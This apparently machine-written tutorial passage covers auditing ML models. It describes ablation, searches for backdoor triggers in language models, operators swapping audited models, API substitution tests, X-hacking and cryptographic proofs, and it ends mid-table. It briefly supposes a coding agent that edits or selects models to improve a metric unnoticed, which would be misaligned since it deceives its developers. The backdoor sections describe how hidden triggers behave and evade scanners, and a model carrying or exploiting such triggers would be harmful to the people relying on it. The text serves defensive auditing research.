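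An auditor needs white-box access to experiment inside the network. In an ablation, she disables one part, for example by setting a unit's activation to zero, and runs the same cases again. If the decisions change, that part mattered for them. If they don't, another part may have compensated, so she may need to disable several parts together.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a piece of information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that decoding information from a network's activations does not show whether the network uses it. For example, a credit model's activations might reveal an applicant's gender only because gender is related to occupation, even if the model's decisions do not depend on gender.

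*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with a harmless backdoor, which made them continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Disabling certain features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, suppressed the change. An auditor who had stopped at the features that detect the trigger could have blamed the wrong part of the network.

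### Searching for hidden triggers

An auditor who changes one feature at a time can miss a model that behaves fairly except when a rare pattern appears. A bank's model might approve anyone whose application contains a particular phrase, yet give normal attributions for every application she tries. To find such a backdoor, she has to search for the trigger.

If a model takes only a few tabular features, the auditor may be able to try most plausible values. This is much harder with a language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases.

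*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of a programme on this problem run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Looking for statistical anomalies in the weights was quick and worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to an input that sets off the backdoor, took more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. Newer methods have had some success on language models with simple triggers.

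Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It makes use of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. It often reproduces training examples, including some that contain the trigger.
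2. Collect the pieces of text that recur most often.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and different from the normal answer, while the question's tokens draw little information from it.
4. Test the ten best candidates on further prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. But its last step needs a suitable measure of changed behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for models that repeat a fixed sentence and another for models that write insecure code. An auditor who looked only for repeated sentences could miss a model with a backdoor that makes it approve certain loans.

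Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the base model, the version before fine-tuning, from the suspect model's weights and measures how strongly the remaining changes act on each token. Most of this pattern is unrelated to backdoors, since the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average and spread in several clean models trained from the same base. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger".

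That result helps locate the trigger but doesn't identify the mechanism. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume an auditor who has the weights and knows what misbehaviour she is worried about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored language models and tested two kinds of search. One used gradients to construct a suspicious prompt, and the other tried single tokens from a long list and ranked them by how often they produced the misbehaviour.

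| Method | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The model's files | Detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code; flagged none of 13 clean models |
| Khilar's reading of the weights | The weights, the base model and about five clean models trained from it | Ranked a token from the trigger first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
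| Hughes and colleagues' gradient search | The weights and a known misbehaviour | Never recovered the planted trigger |
| Hughes and colleagues' list of tokens | Queries and a known misbehaviour | Ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack |

These results are less comparable than they look. Khilar's 14 successes came from two small types of model on an artificial task, and an operator who knows the test can defeat it. Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger in their list of about 24,000 tokens and tried each token in the position where the model had learned to expect the trigger. A real auditor would not know the trigger or its position. At about 150 prompts per token, searching the list takes 3.6 million model runs, and trying every ordered pair of tokens would take about 86 billion. The scanner's lack of false alarms is also limited evidence,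 because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

Finding text that causes misbehaviour does not prove that someone planted it. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, 97% of random tokens made a safety classifier call harmful requests safe. The gradient search kept finding general jailbreaks, which get around a model's refusals without any backdoor. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, which models develop on their own by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass.

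Access to the weights helped Hughes and colleagues to separate the two. For a request that the model normally refuses, they measured σ₁, the largest effect that a small change to the input has on how the internal refusal signal depends on the weights. They then repeated the measurement with a candidate token *c* added:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{request with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{request alone})}$$

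A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the misleading tokens and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

All these methods work best on short, fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, but a comparison of activations between models ranked that text second. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post about triggers defined by meaning, reports that tools based on model internals worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

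An operator may offer to remove a trigger once the auditor has found it. She should be wary of accepting this as a complete repair, because Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty while preserving normal performance. Hughes and colleagues found that removing half of the attention heads, which pass information between tokens, reduced the success of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. With backdoors that made answers negative, removing 90% of the network reduced the general knowledge score to chance but raised the backdoor's success from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

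Khilar reviews proofs that, for some kinds of network, a person who constructs the weights can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Those proofs may not apply to an outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data, but an operator controls all of training. A search that finds no trigger therefore can't rule one out. A bias that affects ordinary applicants is much harder to hide, because the model has to apply it to the kinds of records the auditor can collect, alter and run through the model.

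## When the audited model is not the one in use

A bank that can't hide a bias in the weights it gives an auditor can give her a different model instead. Suppose it decides real loan applications with a model that uses ethnicity and gives the auditor one that ignores it. She computes attributions, changes one feature at a time, disables parts of the network and searches for triggers, but finds no problem because the model she was given has none. Her explanations of that model are accurate, but the bank doesn't use it to decide loans.

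Swapping models is simpler than scaffolding because the bank already knows which model the auditor will see, so it doesn't have to recognise her test inputs. Realistic test inputs and CAD-Detect can expose scaffolding but not a swap.

### Why deeper access to the shown model does not help

Suppose two banks both show an auditor model A, but only the first uses it for its applicants. The second uses model B. Both can give the auditor A's weights, activations, gradients and training data, so every test she runs on A has the same result at both banks. White-box access tells her more about A than black-box access does, but not whether A makes the decisions. For that she needs evidence from real decisions, or a guarantee that the model she holds is the production model.

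Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, a paper they revised in 2026, prove a version of this for regulators who send their queries through a dedicated audit interface that the operator runs. The proof follows the operator's choices:

1. The operator checks whether its production model would pass the fairness test on the auditor's queries. If so, it answers honestly.
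2. If not, it looks for another set of answers that would pass.
3. If no such answers exist, every operator would fail on these queries, so the audit could never find anyone fair.
4. If they do exist, the operator gives them. The auditor sees only answers that a fair model could have given, and she concludes that the operator complies.

The proof assumes that the operator knows the queries and the fairness measure before it answers. It also assumes that the auditor can get answers only through the operator and has no independent idea of what honest answers would be. Keeping the queries secret would help her only a little, because the operator could still answer with a model that is fair to the whole population. She gains more by finding a second source of answers or working out in advance what to expect.

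Researchers have reported mismatches between what operators show to outsiders and what users get. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Meta gave scientists inconsistent data. It also mentions a study of polarisation on Facebook that drew criticism because the recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. None of this proves a deliberate swap, since a faulty interface or a routine update could have the same effect.

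### Comparing audit answers with real decisions

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' two-source audit checks the audit interface against decisions that the operator made for real users:

1. The auditor sends her queries to the audit interface and records the answers.
2. She collects real decisions independently, for example from applicants or from the operator's public website.
3. She matches each real decision to the equivalent query on the audit interface.
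4. She counts the pairs that disagree.
5. She flags the operator as manipulative if the count exceeds a threshold. Separately, she tests whether the audit answers are fair.

The two verdicts are separate because an operator can be unfair without hiding it.

If the matching is perfect, a single disagreement shows that the two sources differ, but the matching is usually imperfect. For example, a hiring tool's audit interface may have a field for the applicant's sex, while the public form has fields only for a name and a CV, so the auditor has to guess the sex from the name. In the experiments, a simple rule based on the last letter of French first names was right 94.2% of the time.

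With an honest operator, the number of disagreements in *n* pairs follows a binomial distribution with error rate *q* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the matching accuracy. The threshold is the smallest number that an honest operator would stay at or below at least 95% of the time. With 127 pairs and 94.2% accuracy, the auditor expects about 7 disagreements from an honest operator, and the threshold is 12. She should therefore raise the alarm at 13 disagreements, which would falsely accuse 3.3% of honest operators. The published procedure raises it at 12, which would falsely accuse 6.6%, more than the intended 5%.

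If the operator changes a share γ of the answers in these pairs, the probability of a disagreement becomes

$$q_\gamma=\gamma p+(1-\gamma)q$$

A changed answer causes a disagreement when the match is right, and an unchanged answer causes one when the match is wrong. For 127 pairs and an alarm at 13, this gives:

| Share of answers changed | Expected disagreements | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
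| 0% | 7 | 3% |
| 2% | 10 | 16% |
| 6% | 14 | 66% |
| 10% | 19 | 94% |
| 32% | 43 | Over 99.9% |

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a 70% chance of detection with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, at a manipulation rate of 32%. Their formula gives a 70% chance at a rate of only about 6%, and near certainty at 32%. The reported 70% appears among their simulation results, so the simulated test was much weaker than the formula predicts.

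Part of the difference may arise because the 32% is a share of refused women only. In the simulation on the Adult data, the production model favoured women only 0.24 times as often as men, and the operator wanted to reach the usual standard of 0.8. If a model approves 50 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women, for example, the operator has to overturn 28 of the 88 refusals of women, or 32%, to bring their approvals to 40. If the cross-checks cover everyone and a third of them are women, as in the Adult data, the operator changes only about 9% of all the answers. The formula then gives a detection rate of about 92%, still well above 70%.

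This suggests a better way to choose the pairs. The auditor can start with women whom the bank actually refused, submit their applications to the audit interface and count how many it approves. The operator must overturn many of these refusals to look fair, so she would face the full 32%.

Detection also depends on how the operator manipulates its answers. With three other methods of reaching the 0.8 standard, the simulated detection rates were 37%, 57% and 80%, with the lowest rate for the method that overturned the smallest share of refusals. More cross-checks help, but they use up queries that the auditor needs for measuring fairness. In one setting, about 340 cross-checks were enough for near-certain detection, but the fairness estimate had a margin of error of 57%. On COMPAS, where the production model was so biased that the operator had to change a large share of its answers, detection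 was close to certain with almost any division of the queries.

### Why the operator must not supply the matching accuracy

An operator can defeat the test by persuading the auditor that her matching is worse than it is. Suppose the operator changes 32% of the answers, so that about 34% of the pairs disagree. If it convinces her that her matching is right only 66% of the time, she will expect 34% of the pairs to disagree even when the operator is honest. Her threshold then rises from 12 disagreements to 52, so the roughly 43 that the manipulation causes look normal. Testing more pairs doesn't help, because the threshold rises with the number of pairs. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that her chance of detecting the manipulation is then no better than her rate of false accusations.

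An operator who changes only a few answers can hide it with a small lie. To hide changes to 6% of the answers, the operator would have to claim an accuracy of about 89% instead of 94.2%, and few auditors would find that suspicious.

The auditor should therefore estimate the accuracy from sources the operator can't influence, such as a census or her own survey. She also has to avoid overestimating it. If she assumes 94.2% and the true figure is 90%, she will accuse about half of all honest operators. The 94.2% comes from favourable conditions, because the experiment used only the ten most common French names for each sex. Romy and Noah are the only names among those 20 that the last-letter rule can't classify.

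If the auditor collects real decisions through the public website and the operator recognises her, it can use the harmless model there too. Decisions that people received before the audit began are safer, which is why FRAUD-Detect uses them. They can still differ from the audit answers for innocent reasons, since the bank may have updated its model, a loan officer may have overruled it, or the applicant's credit record may have changed.

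Even if a comparison finds no disagreements, the audited model may not be the one in use. If the matching is perfect and none of 127 randomly chosen pairs disagree, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the two models differ on fewer than 2.4% of cases, and those could be the discriminatory ones. Two models can also make the same decisions on ordinary applications but have very different attributions, as happened with the doctored loan weights. A match is therefore better evidence for an explanation's conclusions about decisions than for its exact scores.

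### Knowing what honest answers would look like

An auditor without a second source can compare the operator's answers with those she expects from an honest model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this expectation an auditor prior. Their main version is a set of cases whose correct answers she already knows, such as posts that a moderation system should allow. She treats the operator as dishonest if it gets too many of them wrong.

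The auditor has to keep these cases secret, so a public dataset is a poor choice. An operator that knows her labels for them and how many errors she will tolerate can look for answers that are both fair and within her limit. Such answers always exist unless her expectations already rule out a fair model, in which case she doesn't need the audit.

When the operator doesn't know the labels, its best approach is to change as few of its real answers as it can while still looking fair. Let δ be the distance from the auditor's labels to the nearest fair set of answers, and let τ be the largest distance from her labels that she tolerates. If every model within her limit is equally likely, the chance that *n* queries expose the manipulation is

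$$P=1-\frac{J(r)+r\,(1-r^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{J(0)},\qquad J(s)=\int_s^1(1-u^2)^{(n-1)/2}\,du$$

where *r* is δ/τ. The published version, which is written in terms of angles, subtracts the term that this one adds to *J*(*r*). That can give probabilities above 1, and the geometry of the proof requires a plus.

If her labels are already perfectly fair, δ and her chance of detection are both 0, because making the answers fairer also tends to bring them closer to what she expects. If δ equals τ, detection is certain. With 100 queries and δ at a fifth of τ, the chance is about 75%. But real models aren't spread evenly over all possible sets of answers, so experiments are a better guide.

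In those experiments, manipulation could typically hide a parity gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then set the auditor's limit at the error rate of the best model they could train, and increased her labelled cases from 100 to 5,000. The gap an operator could hide shrank to zero when the task was to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, but stayed above zero for another facial attribute and for two models that predicted employment from US census data.

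Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit on them. Loan defaults are much harder to predict. An auditor who checked a bank's answers against who later repaid would have to tolerate many errors, and a dishonest bank could hide its changes among them. The auditor might also mistake an honest bank with a poor model for a dishonest one.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, use another kind of prior, knowledge of the type of model, for what they call manipulation-proof auditing. They assume that the operator can change its model as long as the answers it has already given stay the same. The auditor keeps querying until all models of the known type that fit those answers have almost the same parity gap, so her estimate of the gap remains about right whichever of them the operator then uses.

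This works well for simple models. Suppose a bank approves all men above one income cutoff and all women above another, and income takes 1,000 possible values. The auditor can find each cutoff in about ten queries by halving the range each time. After about 20 answers, the bank can't move either cutoff without contradicting an earlier answer.

A very flexible model can give those 20 answers and still treat everyone else in any way at all, so the auditor has no such shortcut. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a model can fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing queries beats picking them at random. In the paper's experiments, models with a large capacity to fit data were also harder to audit robustly. An auditor of a large neural network therefore can't expect a clever choice of queries to make up for the operator's freedom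 to change the answers she hasn't checked.

Manipulation-proof auditing also doesn't prevent a swap by itself. In the two-source paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues object that it assumes the operator is consistent. A bank that gives 20 answers to the auditor and different ones to its applicants violates that assumption, and the auditor can discover this only by comparing the answers she received with the bank's real decisions.

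### Substitution behind language-model interfaces

People who pay for access to a language model face a similar problem, because the provider can answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 interfaces from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models. The model that the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but does not prove it.

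Most tests for substitution compare two samples of answers, such as one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the suspect interface. An auditor could also test directly for a swap by comparing answers from an operator's audit interface with answers from its public one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts that two sources write in response to the same prompts. They measure the similarity *k* of two texts by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If *x* and *x*′ are texts from the first source, and *y* and *y*′ are texts from the second, the distance between the sources is

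$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Suppose two texts from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but texts from different sources agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To test whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor shuffles the texts between the sources many times and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large.

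With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test usually detected models that had been watermarked or quantised (stored at lower numerical precision to save money). It detected a switch to an entirely different model every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial interfaces for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed from those weights as much as another company's model would.

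A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a quantised model with those from the original. When the quantised model supplied 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged an honest one. Other text-based checks did badly even without mixing. Classifiers trained to tell quantised models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself rarely revealed more than its family and developer.

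Honest providers complicate the comparison, because they use different settings. One may add its own system prompt, and another may sample words at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for this. The auditor runs her own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising it finds each answer. For each token *t*, she takes the surprisal *sₜ* (the negative logarithm of its probability), the surprisal *Hₜ* that she would expect on average, and its variance σₜ². The score for an answer is

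$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

The auditor first adjusts the temperature of her copy of the model so that the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. Then she counts the answers that still score above 3. She sets the alarm threshold by running the same procedure on her copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

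Gao and colleagues' test never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests when the company calibrated it for the same range of honest settings. Neither did the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks where each answer ranks among answers from the auditor's own copy of the model. The company adapted both tests, so these comparisons may favour its own method. *API-TAIL* also reports that the new test missed 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings.

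*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that an auditor can run without the weights. The auditor repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, then compares how often it picks each option with the frequencies from a trusted interface. These frequencies differ between models, so they can help identify a model, but they also change with the settings. After minor changes to the settings, the test wrongly flagged an unchanged Claude model in up to 31% of audits. After moderate changes, such as adding an instruction to answer directly, it flagged an unchanged DeepSeek model almost every time. This would be a serious weakness when comparing an audit interface with a consumer product, which often has its own system prompt.

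### What log-probabilities add

All the tests so far need only text from the suspect interface. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see log-probabilities, often for several possible tokens and not just the one the model chose. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They repeat this ten times for each of two samples, average each token's log-probability within each sample, and compute

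$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where *m* is the number of different tokens and the two terms are token *i*'s averages in the two samples. The averaging matters because log-probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next even when nothing has changed. As before, shuffling the samples shows whether chance could explain the difference.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per audit | Result |
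|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text and a trusted copy or interface | About 250 | Median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models |
| Miao and colleagues | Text and a trusted interface | 250, plus 5,000 once for the reference | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for each of four models under complete substitution |
| *API-TAIL* | Text and the advertised model's weights | 200 | Caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings; at most 6.9% false alarms at any of 26 honest interfaces |
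| Chauvin and colleagues | Log-probabilities and an earlier sample | 10, plus 10 for the earlier sample | AUROC of 0.915 for small changes to a model |

Gao and colleagues' text-based test had an AUROC of 0.670 on the same small changes. Using it to test an interface every hour for a year would cost about $146, compared with $0.14 for the log-probability test, which could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

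Checking is cheap enough to continue after an audit ends. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 interfaces for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. An auditor could take a first sample during the audit and then watch for a swap. She would miss any swap made before that sample, and she couldn't tell a new model from new hardware or software. The provider must also return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the interfaces that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. Cai and colleagues point out that checking which model is in use, rather than whether it has changed, also requires a trusted copy for comparison.

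A provider that recognises the test requests can answer them with the genuine model and use the substitute for everyone else. It can easily spot the letter "x" sent every hour, or the same multiple-choice question asked 50 times. *API-TAIL* sends each prompt only once and draws its prompts from real conversations, code and mathematics, so its requests should be harder to recognise. Transcripts from ordinary users would be safer still, provided the auditor knows exactly what the users asked. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test yet works reliably against a determined provider, and they suggest secure hardware that can certify which model produced an answer.

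## What code, training records and cryptographic proofs add

Suppose the auditor has confirmed that the model she holds is the one that decides real loans, and she can run any experiment on its weights. The bank may still have trained hundreds of equally accurate models and kept the one with the most convenient decisions or explanations. The chosen model contains no trace of the others, so she can learn about them only from the bank's code and training records.

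### Editing a model or choosing among many

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues call this soft manipulation. In hard manipulation, someone edits the parameters of a finished model. Either way, the final model has to perform about as well as the one an honest analyst would have chosen. The paper measures performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so a lower score is better.

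Editing gives the operator more control. Many models compute

$$f(x)=\psi\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x)\big)$$

where *φ*(*x*) is the model's internal description of a case, *θ* is a list of adjustable numbers, and *ψ* turns the total into a probability. In a set of decision trees, *φ*(*x*) records which leaf of each tree the applicant ends up in, and *θ* holds the points for each leaf. Chou and colleagues prove that someone can change any one person's prediction to any value without changing the others on record, provided that nobody's description is a weighted sum of other people's. Large models usually meet this condition.

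The tests used German Credit, Adult, COMPAS and HELOC, a set of about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. With one exception in Adult, an edit could reverse any decision in the validation data while keeping the Brier score within 1% of the reference model's.

Editing a model leaves evidence in its files. If the auditor reruns the original training code on the original data, she gets the unedited model, whose weights don't match the ones she was shown. The edited model may also be suspiciously large. The one for COMPAS had 24,000 trees with 616,100 leaves, for a dataset of 5,278 defendants.

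For soft manipulation, Chou and colleagues trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset. They used six types of model and varied ordinary choices such as data preparation, settings and random seeds. Then they counted the people for whom at least one near-equal model reversed the reference model's decision:

| Dataset | Brier score within 1% | Within 1%, with extra checks | Brier score within 5% |
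|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Adult | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German Credit | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The extra checks covered how well a model ranks people, how closely its probabilities match actual rates and, where the data included protected groups, how equally it treats those groups. These checks helped, but on the German Credit dataset the operator could still reverse a third of the decisions.

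These figures allow a different model for each person, so a bank that uses one model for everybody can't reverse all those decisions at once. The danger is greatest when a single decision is in dispute, because the bank can search for a respectable model that also refuses the applicant after she complains.

Soft manipulation can also change a general conclusion. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California comes from climate change. The reference model's estimate was 32%. Among models within 1% of its Brier score, estimates ranged from −11% to 48%, where a negative value means climate change reduced the risk. With the extra checks, the range was 1% to 32%.

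### What each kind of record reveals

Chou and colleagues set out what an auditor could detect as she receives more material. Each row of the table adds to the one above:

| The auditor receives | Edited parameters | A model chosen from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Undetected, because documents can describe the edit vaguely | Undetected, because a search for a good model is easy to justify |
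| Black-box queries | Undetected, because answers don't reveal edited parameters | Undetected, because the chosen model answers consistently |
| Training data and code | Detected, because the code leads to the unedited model | Undetected, because the code and data reproduce the chosen model exactly |
| A pre-registered plan | Detected, for the same reason | Detected, because the model has to come from the planned search |

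"Undetected" here means that the auditor can't tell that anyone manipulated the model. She can still use queries to find out whether the model relies on ethnicity.

The table is based on the assumption that operators will not lie outright in their disclosures, because the penalties for fabrication can be severe. Under this assumption, an operator might call an edit "post-processing" but would not invent a training script. This is plausible for a closely supervised bank, but less so for a company that expects nobody to check. Chou and colleagues also warn that the manipulation can be unintentional. A coding agent told to improve a metric might edit or select models in this way without its developer noticing.

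A review of 54 laws, rules, guidance documents and standards, in fields from insurance to forensic DNA analysis, found that every field required some documentation. None required pre-registration, which researchers sometimes do voluntarily.

### Searching for a convenient explanation

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of search to SHAP explanations. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only the statistically significant results.

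Researchers trained an ordinary random forest on each of 23 datasets and noted the forest's most important feature. They then ran automated model-building software for an hour per dataset, looking for more accurate models in which that feature was not among the top three. They found none for about a third of the datasets. For another third, the feature was outside the top three in almost every more accurate model. In data on heart disease, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height.

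A search aimed at a particular explanation was faster and found a suitable model in under six minutes for 14 of the 23 datasets. In a longer test, Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the importance of 92 features, the top four in each dataset. For 20 of these features, they found no model accurate enough to defend, which they take as a sign that those features resist X-hacking.

The main weakness is that features can be redundant. If two carry much the same information, a model can rely on either and be equally accurate, so the operator can choose which one the SHAP values show as important. Sharma and colleagues conclude that if all the features were independent, nobody could change the SHAP values without changing the accuracy. The features in credit records are far from independent, since income, savings, postcode and ethnicity are all related.

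*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated model-building packages, H2O and AutoGluon, on 28 datasets. H2O produced fewer models with nearly equal performance, but their explanations differed much more, which left H2O's users more exposed to X-hacking.

Choosing among equally accurate models is not wrong in itself. A bank makes its decisions fairer if it finds one that treats men and women more equally and uses it for everybody. The search becomes deceptive if the bank presents the chosen model's explanation as the only one the data support. It is worse if the decisions still follow ethnicity and the bank has merely found a model whose explanation attributes them to postcode.

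An auditor who has the training data can test for X-hacking with what Sharma and colleagues call an explanation histogram:

1. Run an automated search over the kinds of model and data preparation that a reasonable analyst might use.
2. Keep the models that are at least as accurate as the operator's.
3. Compute the same SHAP measure for each, with the same cases and background data.
4. Plot the results and see where the operator's value falls. A value at the extreme end, or outside the range altogether, is consistent with X-hacking.

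About one honest operator in twenty will have a value in the most extreme 5%, so an unusual value is only a reason to ask how the bank chose its model. The test is also weakest when X-hacking is easiest, because if almost every accurate model gives ethnicity a low rank, an operator who wanted that result looks the same as one who got it by chance.

### Registering the search in advance

With pre-registration, the operator gives someone a written plan before building the model, and the auditor later checks that the final model follows from the plan. Sharma and colleagues point out that the plan has to cover the range of models and settings the software may try. It also has to fix how the operator will choose among the results, using a rule that picks out one model, such as "the lowest Brier score on these held-out records". Several models could meet a rule like "a model with good accuracy".

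A bank that must register its training plan in advance can still choose the model it wants, because it already holds the data. It can search in private and then register a plan that leads to that model. The auditor can make this harder by drawing the random seed, or the split between training and validation records, after the bank has registered. Chance then partly determines which of many near-equal models scores best, so the bank can't know the result beforehand.

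Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, where it takes little effort. It is less suitable for credit models, because banks keep updating them and may change what the models predict. For credit models, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that anyone reviewing a disputed refusal uses the model that made it. This would stop a bank from finding a more convenient model after a complaint, but the bank could still choose one before launch.

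### Proving an explanation while keeping the model secret

Operators often refuse to hand over models and training data because they are trade secrets. Cryptography offers a way to prove some facts about a model without revealing it, which also removes the need to assume that the operator is telling the truth about those facts. For the loan model, it works like this:

1. The bank combines its weights with a random number, computes a short string from them and publishes the string. This is a commitment. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't feasibly find other weights that match it.
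2. For each applicant, the bank supplies the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that establishes a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed weights produced this decision and this explanation.
3. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment. An honest bank's proof always passes, and a false one has only a negligible chance of passing.
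4. The auditor tests the model behind the same commitment. If the bank then switches to another model, its proofs to applicants fail unless it publishes a new commitment, which everyone can see.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step in assuring an insurer's customers that the certified model is deciding their claims, which is to send them a cryptographic proof with the decision. Such a proof establishes more than the two-source test, which compares audit answers with real decisions and must allow for errors in matching them. But it protects only people who receive a proof and check it, because a decision without one could have come from any model.

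### How ExpProof proves a LIME explanation

In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built the first system of this kind for explanations. It uses four checks to prove that the bank ran LIME correctly.

The first check prevents the bank from choosing random copies of the application that support the explanation it wants to give. The bank commits to one random number beforehand, the applicant sends another, and their sum determines the copies, so neither side controls them. The second check covers the weights that LIME gives to nearer and more distant copies. The third proves that the committed model gave the stated answer for every copy.

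The last check is on the linear formula that LIME fits to those answers. Fitting it inside the proof would be slow, so the bank fits it outside and proves that it is close to the best possible. Let *l*(*w*) be the quantity that LIME minimises, which combines the formula's error with a penalty for complexity, and let *w*\* be the best formula. The bank supplies extra numbers *u* and *v* that give a lower bound *g*(*u*, *v*) on what any formula could achieve. Then

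$$l(w)-l(w^*)\le l(w)-g(u,v)\le\varepsilon$$

The applicant's software only has to confirm that the second gap is at most *ε*, a small tolerance.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on Adult, German Credit and a dataset of credit card defaults. The models were neural networks with two layers of 16 units, which have only several hundred weights, and forests of five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 altered copies of the input and named five features. They also tested BorderLIME, a variant that first moves to a nearby point where the decision changes, because far from any such point all the copies get the same answer and LIME has nothing to explain.

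*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) does something similar for images. Its network compares satellite photographs to decide whether a landowner has kept enough vegetation to earn carbon credits. If someone disputes the result, a jury receives a map of the image regions that influenced it, with a proof. Score-CAM, the method that produces the map, masks the image in different ways and records how the network's score changes.

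| What the operator proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
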